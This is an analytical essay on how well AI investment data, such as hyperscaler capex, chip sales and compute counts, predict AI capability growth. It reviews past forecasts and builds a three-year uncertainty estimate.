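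A bigger worry is that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the ECI with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

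A constant gap of that size would not affect growth rates. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If that continues, a forecast of METR's time horizon will become less and less informative about what AI can do at work.

### Why rising together proves little

Suppose one series, X, grows at a steady rate g, and another, Y, grows at a steady rate h. On a logarithmic scale both are straight lines, so each predicts the other perfectly:

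> ln Y = (h / g) × ln X + constant

Two series that both rise over the same period will tend to correlate even if neither affects the other. Gartner's count of phones with generative AI features more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, so it would also correlate with the time horizon.

A forecaster could associate each doubling of capex with a 19-fold rise in the time horizon, each doubling of the world's H100e with a fourfold rise, or each doubling of OpenAI's H100e with a threefold rise. All three describe recent growth about equally well, but their forecasts would differ widely if capex levels off while OpenAI keeps renting a larger share of the world's chips.

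Capability can also drive investment. Epoch AI points out that ChatGPT's success set off the boom in chip spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for AI coding surged, and in April the company signed contracts for several more gigawatts of computing. Better models probably came first in this case, although a chart would show only that revenue, computing and capability all rose.

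To tell whether a series drives capability or only rises alongside it, a forecaster needs cases where compute doesn't simply grow with time. Models released in the same month can use very different amounts of compute, and developers with similar models can have very different budgets. Turning points also help, because a series that drives capability should change course before capability does or at the same time.

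### Comparing models

The largest study of this kind covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, its release period and its developer:

> log-odds of a correct answer = scaling + release period + developer + everything else

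Because the formula includes the release period, the estimated effect of scaling comes from differences between models of a similar age. Ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

Training compute explained only 32% of the variation across all models, but 45% among the major developers. Differences between developers explained 14–34%, depending on the sample, and shared algorithmic progress explained 3–10%. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models. Even within one company, a model near the top for efficiency used its training compute 41 times as effectively as one near the bottom.

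Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, and report that frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

That growth figure looks too high. Their formula counts six FLOP per parameter for each training token, which gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B (70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens). GPT-4.5 would then have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times what 100,000 H100s could do in 165 days at full rated speed, the top of Epoch AI's range for that run. The middle of the range, at 35% utilisation, implies growth of about 300-fold, which is a third less on a logarithmic scale. Scaling would still have contributed a lot, but probably less than the headline suggests.

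The sample also ends just as reasoning models were becoming common, so the study can't show whether training compute still explains as much.

Whitfill and colleagues ran a cleaner but much smaller test, comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within a family, so differences in algorithms should not distort the result. When Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

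The line flattened at the top. The Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the R² rose to 0.949. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families. They also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

### Comparing developers

A developer's computing power only roughly matches the capability of its models. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had about a third more computing power than Anthropic, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind looked behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at agentic coding. Meta's laboratory had computing power equal to about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and was still trying to catch up.

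Five developers are too few for a statistical test, and the margins of error on their H100e estimates overlap. A developer probably needs a great deal of computing power to compete at the frontier, but having somewhat more than a rival probably doesn't determine who leads.

A developer's computing power is a better guide to how fast it can improve than to how it ranks against other developers. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold and Anthropic's grows fivefold, those numbers would be a poor basis for predicting which company will have the better model next year.

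### Turning points

Capability growth sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. It found acceleration in three of the measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

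The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

No spending series sped up when frontier capability did. Hyperscaler capex and the world's computing power both kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, then grew about 70% a year. Developers could have used the extra chips for the models of 2024, so capability may have followed sales by a year. But with only one jump in sales and one acceleration in capability to compare, the timing could also be a coincidence.

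Changes in how developers use compute offer a more direct explanation. Reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, which used little compute at first, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. For example, if its share of training compute rises from 1% to 30% in two years while the total quadruples each year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 480-fold, or about 22-fold a year. Once the share stays at 30%, that compute can grow only fourfold a year, as fast as the total.

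*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, uses this reasoning to predict that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. Neither the original shift nor its end would show up in capex or chip sales, because both happen within the training budget.

The acceleration is also a problem for the simplest link between computing and capability. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018–2019, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. If the two still moved together, time horizons doubling every 3.6 months would require computing to grow tenfold a year. OpenAI's total computing has been growing about fourfold a year, which would imply time horizons doubling every six months.

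A second possible turning point appears at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR published what it could in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that AI's help with research might account for about 80% of it.

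The estimate isn't very stable. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The jump in Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 fits this argument, although the bill doesn't show how much went to experiments.

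### Does algorithmic progress need computing?

Researchers broadly agree about how fast algorithms improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold annual fall. Mertens and colleagues find a 7.5-fold improvement between periods about 1.6 years apart, which is also about 3.5-fold a year.

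Measuring this requires separating better algorithms from more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so with a simple equation:

> capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe gives k, the gain from compute alone. Any further improvement over time shows up in b. For instance, if ten times the compute adds 10 points within a family, and a new model scores 5 points higher than an old one with the same compute, the algorithmic improvement is equivalent to using about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as much compute.

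The dispute is about why algorithms improve. Many estimates treat the improvement as a steady yearly rate, as if it would continue whatever happened to computing. Whitfill and colleagues instead treat it as a product of experiments:

> growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)
>
> growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

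Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research computing, both grow at the same rate as the total, so in the model growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing. Delays are longer at higher reliability. Under OpenAI's projections, a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

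Experiments probably matter. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* notes that some ideas can only be tested by training large models, and that methods for splitting work across chips need many chips to test even when the training run is short. OpenAI's final training runs took up only about a tenth of its R&D computing in 2024, which suggests that developers consider experiments worth a lot of money.

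Growth in training compute can also produce apparent algorithmic progress without new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain comes from scaling, because some methods help more at larger scales. For example, a method might halve the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP but cut it 20-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the method's measured advantage rises by about a third each year.

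How much a slowdown matters depends heavily on which view is right. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, and then growth in computing falls to twofold:

| How algorithms depend on computing | Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Combined yearly growth | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3× | 12× | 3.6 months |
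| Not at all | 3× | 6× | 5.0 months |
| Half | 2.3× | 4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Entirely | 1.7× | 3.5× | 7.2 months |

(The table assumes that the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of combined growth.)

If algorithms improve independently of computing, computing accounts for only about 56% of progress in this example. Forecasters would then need a separate measure of algorithmic progress as well as investment data, but an error in spending growth would affect the forecast less. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments, the same error affects the whole forecast, and forecasters would need to track all the computing that developers use for research, not just their largest training run.

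AI labour complicates both views. Tadepalli uses a model in which researchers and computing contribute together:

> software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI would have to raise researchers' effective labour 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing, or threefold with twice the computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and that training compute keeps growing at its old pace. She calculates that doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold rise in labour at first, and perhaps tenfold now, because the easier ideas get used up sooner.

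A forecaster who counts only the compute used for training and experiments would also miss the compute used to run AI agents that do research, even though hyperscaler capex includes the chips those agents run on.

### Cheap but capable models

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's cheaper versions of GPT-5 scores of 142.0 (GPT-5 mini) and 138.8 (GPT-5 nano). Both are well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models available 14 months earlier. Such results from small models seem at first to break the link between investment and capability.

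Mertens and colleagues find the same pattern in training compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over their sample. When small developers are included, the drop is almost 8,000-fold.

These models show that matching an old frontier gets much cheaper, which is different from advancing the frontier. Developers can also train small models partly on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. Counting only the small model's own training run then misses much of the investment behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because they would distort the relationship between compute and capability.

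Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its low costs, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. Their estimate for Microsoft, which has released many small models, is about 60 times. Most of DeepSeek's performance therefore came from the compute it used and from advances that other developers shared.

Models with publicly available weights are a harder test of the link between compute and capability, since many come from developers with much less computing power than OpenAI. In 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months, or 8 points on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025. With a lag this short, a small budget is weak evidence that a developer is far behind, even if advancing the frontier still takes a large one.

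GPT-5 is the most awkward case because it was at the frontier but probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. In this case, OpenAI's total compute tracked progress much better than the compute used in its largest training run.

### Ranking the series

The ranking below runs from 1 (best) to 6. How closely each series tracks capability is partly a judgement, because most of the statistical studies relate capability to the training compute of individual models, not to a developer's total.

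| Series | Closeness to capability | Timeliness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' H100e | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest known training run | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| World H100e | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hyperscaler capex | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| US data-centre construction | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Frontier developers' compute, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), is the series most closely tied to frontier capability because it includes experiments as well as final training runs. But outsiders can update it only when developers disclose something, and even for OpenAI the two methods of estimating growth disagree. The compute used in the largest known training run would be nearly as closely tied to capability if developers published it.

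World H100e is the best single series to use regularly. It accounts for better chips, which capex does not, and Epoch AI can update it within months from chip makers' revenue. It can't show developers taking a larger share of the chips, so a forecaster should check it against any new figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia's revenue and capex are more useful for noticing a change early. If both slowed for several quarters, the supply of computing would almost certainly grow more slowly too, although developers could keep increasing their own computing for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Data-centre construction gives the earliest warning, because companies put up buildings before filling them. Soto and colleagues suggest that rising capex with flat construction starts could be an early sign of supply constraints.

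None of the six series separates research from serving customers, the split that matters most if algorithmic progress depends on experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Regular figures of this kind from several developers would probably rank first for closeness, but a single snapshot from one company can't give a growth rate.

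## How accurate are capability forecasts built on investment data?

Since 2020, forecasts of AI spending have usually been too low, sometimes by about 40% even for the following year. Forecasts of what the spending would achieve have been much less accurate. In a three-year forecast made today, future spending accounts for about 4% of the uncertainty, while algorithmic progress and the share of computing used for training account for nearly three quarters.

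### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing a human brain does, to estimate how much computing it would take to train AGI. Then she forecast spending on the largest training run, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. Together these give effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Her median forecast was that effective compute would reach the requirement in the 2050s.

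Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this forecast, and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it, with growth rates that Epoch AI later measured:

| | Forecast yearly growth | Measured yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× (3.6 / 1.3) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Underestimating it made the forecast of effective compute about 65 times too low over five years. The error in training compute made the forecast only 3.5 times too low, partly because it left out the trend towards longer training runs. Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and the price of computing.

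Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, the computing needed to match an early model called AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no model can do yet. She warned that she had researched this part of her model least. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

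In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the model's date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. He reached a date around 2030 by also lowering the model's estimate of how much computing full automation needs, because he thought current models could already do some AI research. Nobody can check that estimate until someone builds a system capable of full automation. But the first change alone shows that errors in other growth rates can move the date by years even when the spending forecast is nearly correct.

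Cotra's spending forecast was less accurate for individual training runs. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that year, cost about $490 million to train. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that, as of July 2026, the most expensive known run had still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers had billions to spend on computing, but they used most of the money for experiments and serving customers.

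Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single values for algorithmic progress and computing prices instead of ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027 (*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, in *Situational Awareness*). The hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2026 totals nearly $800 billion, of which 50–80% is probably for AI, and other companies are investing too. Goldman Sachs estimates $765 billion of AI capex for the year, based on analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's revenue. Aschenbrenner's 2026 figure was therefore probably too low, by up to about a third.

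In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue. He extrapolated that a large technology company could earn AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but Anthropic, one of the two largest sellers of frontier models, had only just passed a rate of $47 billion a year in May. Investment still exceeded his projection, because hyperscalers could pay for data centres with money from their older businesses. His forecast that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 can't be judged yet.

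The April 2025 compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Growth at a constant rate would give about 19 million at the end of 2025 and 43 million at the end of 2026. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that continues, the total will reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, and the forecast will be about 17% too low after 21 months, which is a good result for a market growing this quickly. The scenario's capability forecast, in which AI automates AI research during 2027, cannot be checked yet.

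### Why analysts kept raising their estimates

Financial analysts have done worse over shorter periods. According to I/O Fund, an investment research firm, estimates of AI-related capital spending in 2025 started at $250 billion and later passed $405 billion. The four largest hyperscalers spent $416 billion that year, so the first estimate was about 40% too low.

The same thing happened with 2026:

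| Forecast of 2026 capex | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | Before third-quarter results, 2025 | $465 billion |
| Analysts' consensus | After those results | $527 billion |
| Five hyperscalers, as widely forecast | December 2025 | over $600 billion |
| Four companies' own guidance | January 2026 | over $640 billion |
| Epoch AI's trend for five companies | February 2026 | $770 billion |
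| Four companies' own guidance | October 2026 | $720–740 billion |

The first two rows come from Goldman Sachs, and the third from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). The guidance comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a newer post on the Platformonomics blog. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now gives $777 billion for 2026. If Goldman Sachs and Vanguard count roughly the same companies, the autumn 2025 consensus was again about 40% too low.

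FactSet notes that analysts have revised their estimates in line with company guidance, and companies have tended to issue low guidance and raise it later. Analysts also keep expecting growth to peak soon, and keep pushing back the date when they expect the peak.

Epoch AI's trend did much better. Its February projection for the first quarter of 2026 was less than 1% too low. The third quarter is a harder test, because forecasting one quarter ahead is fairly easy. The trend gives about $203 billion for all five companies in that quarter. Fitzgerald, who also counts finance leases, finds that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion.

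Extrapolation has worked well because growth has been steady, but it can't predict a turning point. The Federal Reserve's forecast, which is based on individual building projects, has also been accurate so far. It would be more likely to detect a turning point, since new plans should decline before spending does.

### Can companies keep paying for it?

The strongest reason to expect a turning point is that capex is growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' cash capex has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, has grown about 23%. If those trends continue, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date shifts by about a quarter either way, depending on the period the trend covers and on seasonal adjustment.

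Epoch AI projected from each company's own trend that Alphabet's free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. Fitzgerald reports that both companies, along with Amazon, already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's quarter included a European fine and a large payment for inventory, so its free cash flow may turn positive again. The four largest companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

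If capex and cash flow meet at $800 billion a year and both trends continue, the companies will need about $170 billion of outside money in the first year after that, $700 billion in the second and $1.7 trillion in the third. FactSet puts their total debt at about $700 billion, so in the second year they would have to raise about as much as they owe today. These funding estimates leave out dividends and share buybacks, which also use cash.

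Outside money can also keep capex growing at 70% for only a limited time. If investors paid for at most a third of capex, the companies would reach that limit about 15 months after the crossing, around the end of 2027, and capex could then grow only as fast as cash flow. If cash flow grew 40% a year instead of 23%, they would reach it about ten months later.

For now, though, most of these companies can borrow a lot more. FactSet finds that four of the five have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It considers downgrades of those four unlikely in the short to medium term. All five are profitable. Amazon told investors it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

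Oracle is the exception. S&P cut its credit rating in July to one notch above speculative grade, citing its capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Signs of strain elsewhere are milder. Investors offered to buy 2.5 times as much debt as Amazon was selling in a recent $25 billion bond issue, compared with 3.2 times in March.

Frontier developers have to borrow against revenue they haven't earned yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to a computing programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

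The interest rates show how lenders see the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt, and $24 billion of that pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no such promise and pays 8.5%. The 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That seems right for the next year or so, but the deals depend heavily on suppliers' credit. Google partly backs lenders on most of the remaining $15 billion, which pays for data centres, so lenders took on only about a tenth of the total without a supplier's backing. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would require up to $690 billion, and Broadcom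 would have to back as much as $600 billion if it supported the same proportion.

The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is replacing computing as the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. The executives on its panel work for Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, neoclouds with no large older business to pay for construction. Capital could well limit companies like these years before it limits Microsoft.

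Financing therefore probably won't stop capex from growing in 2027, but three more years of 70% growth would require either much faster growth in cash flow or lending on an unprecedented scale. Current forecasts show growth slowing. Fitzgerald thinks four companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37%. Vanguard's consensus forecast is that spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly flat until 2030. Given analysts' record of underestimating spending, that plateau is better treated as a low estimate than as a central one.

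### A three-year forecast

The chain formula introduced at the beginning can now be used to forecast how much computing frontier developers will use each year for final training runs, and specifically how much that amount will grow from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. Measuring a whole year's runs fixes the formula's time term, so only seven terms can change.

The spending total has to include all equipment still in service. If equipment lasts five years, the total for 2022 to 2026 is $1.75 trillion by Vanguard's figures. The total for 2025 to 2029 is $4.6 trillion under the analysts' consensus, or 2.6 times as much. If spending instead grows at Epoch AI's rate of 72% a year, the total for 2025 to 2029 is $8.8 trillion, or 5 times as much as for 2022 to 2026.

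The other terms have ranges based on the estimates discussed earlier. The last row adds algorithmic progress, which turns training compute into effective compute:

| Term | Growth over three years | Low case | High case | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.6–5.0× | Analysts' consensus | 72% a year | 4% |
| AI share of spending | 1.0–1.6× | Stays the same | Rises from 50% to 80% | 2% |
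| Chip share | 0.83–1.28× | Falls from 60% to 50% | Rises to 77% | 2% |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3–3.4× | Improves 10% a year | Improves 50% a year | 8% |
| Frontier developers' share | 1.0–1.7× | Stays the same | Rises from 47% to 80% | 3% |
| Training share | 0.4–2.5× | Falls from 7% to 3% | Rises from 7% to 18% | 31% |
| Utilisation | 0.5–1.3× | More reinforcement learning | Better software | 8% |
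| Algorithmic progress | 4.9–43× | 1.7× a year | 3.5× a year | 43% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The chip share is based on FactSet's estimate that processors and servers rose from about 43% of capex in 2022 to about 60% in 2026, and the high case continues that trend. The high case for computing per dollar matches the past year, when capacity grew 2.6-fold and capex about 1.75-fold. The training share starts from OpenAI's 7% in 2024, and its high case is 18%, the share of its computing budget that MiniMax spent on final runs.

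To combine the ranges, treat each one as a 90% interval and take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

> error of one term: e = ½ × ln(high / low)
>
> combined error: E = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

The error in the natural log is about 0.3 for spending and about 0.9 for the training share. Because the errors are squared before they are added, the training share counts about eight times as much as spending. The combined error for the seven terms of training compute is 1.25, so the forecast could be too high or too low by a factor of about 3.5 (e^1.25).

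Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 11-fold growth in training compute over three years, with a 90% range of 3-fold to 37-fold. This is well below the historical pace of 4–5 times a year, which would give at least 64-fold growth. The forecast is lower partly because it weights the analysts' plateau and Epoch AI's trend equally and holds the training share constant in the central case. It could be too low if developers move compute from experiments to final runs.

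Effective compute grows about 150-fold (range: 30-fold to 800-fold) when algorithmic progress is included. The lower figure for algorithmic progress, 1.7-fold a year, applies if algorithms improve only through experiments and growth in computing slows.

In the earlier slowdown example, 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute corresponds to METR's time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. By that rule, the best public models would go from a 27-hour time horizon to a one-month one between late 2027 and late 2028. Whitfill and colleagues' simple trend pointed to 2029, because they wrote before the faster doubling was established. The true range is wider, because the conversion rule is uncertain and METR has no month-long tasks to test it on.

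The errors may also be correlated. If lenders pulled back, spending and the frontier developers' share would probably fall together. In the extreme case, where every term in training compute was off in the same direction, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 18 instead of 3.5. The table's range does not cover a collapse in spending. If capex fell back to its 2025 level for three years, the spending in service would still grow, but only 1.4-fold.

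### What a widening definition does

The forecast so far assumes that the investment data are correct. Now suppose that the definition of AI spending widens by 10% a year, so that each year's figure includes 10% more than it would have under the previous year's definition. After three years, the measured level is a third too high:

> 1.10³ = 1.33

If nobody notices the drift and the forecast extends the measured growth rate, it puts growth in training compute at 14-fold instead of 11-fold. Unlike the errors in the table, this one always has the same sign, so it moves the whole range up instead of widening it.

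The effect on the capability forecast is small. Effective compute in the central forecast grows 5.3-fold a year, so an extra third equals about two months of progress. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing, the same error also inflates the forecast of algorithmic progress, and the total effect is nearly four months. For comparison, the 90% range for effective compute extends about a year in each direction.

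### How accurate the data need to be

A reasonable standard is that errors in the investment data should be at most a quarter as large as all the other errors combined on the logarithmic scale. At that size, independent data errors would widen the forecast's range by only 3%. The next table shows the largest error in measured growth that meets this standard, added up over the whole forecast. It assumes that errors in the other growth rates persist from year to year:

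| Length of forecast | World's computing power | Training compute | Effective compute | Definition widening by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| Three years | 18% | 37% | 51% | 33% |
| Five years | 35% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

If the definition of AI investment widened by 10% a year, the data would be too inaccurate for forecasting the world's computing power over any of these periods. They would be barely accurate enough for forecasting training compute and easily accurate enough for effective compute. Investment data need to be most accurate for predicting the supply of chips, because each later step towards capability adds its own uncertainty.

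The accuracy needed in yearly growth data hardly changes with the length of the forecast. For capability, it is about 15% a year at every length, because drift and the other errors build up together. If the other errors partly cancelled out from year to year, a five-year forecast would need data accurate to about 11% a year.

Some of the series already meet this standard. The interval around Epoch AI's capex trend is within 4% of the central estimate, which is accurate enough for the strictest case in the table. Comparing Gartner's January 2026 forecast with its September 2025 figure overstates a year's growth by 19%, which is too much for any one-year forecast. Microsoft's cash capex overstated growth in the company's broader measure by more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's total capex understated AWS's growth by about 11% in 2025, which is acceptable for effective compute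 but borderline for training compute.

A one-time change in definition distorts a growth rate less when growth is measured over a longer period. The 19% jump in Gartner's figures would distort a four-year growth rate by only about 4% a year. Short forecasts also depend on when chips start working. At the end of 2025, an installation time of three months instead of six meant a third more working chips, which is a larger difference than any error in the table for a one-year forecast.

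Over five years, uncertainty about future spending is much larger than any plausible error in the records of past spending. If capex keeps growing 72% a year, it will reach $11.7 trillion in 2031, and the amount in service will be 15 times what it is now. If capex stays near the analysts' plateau of $1.2 trillion, the amount in service will be 3.3 times what it is now. More accurate capex data would barely narrow that gap, but better evidence about hyperscalers' cash flow and how much lenders will lend could.
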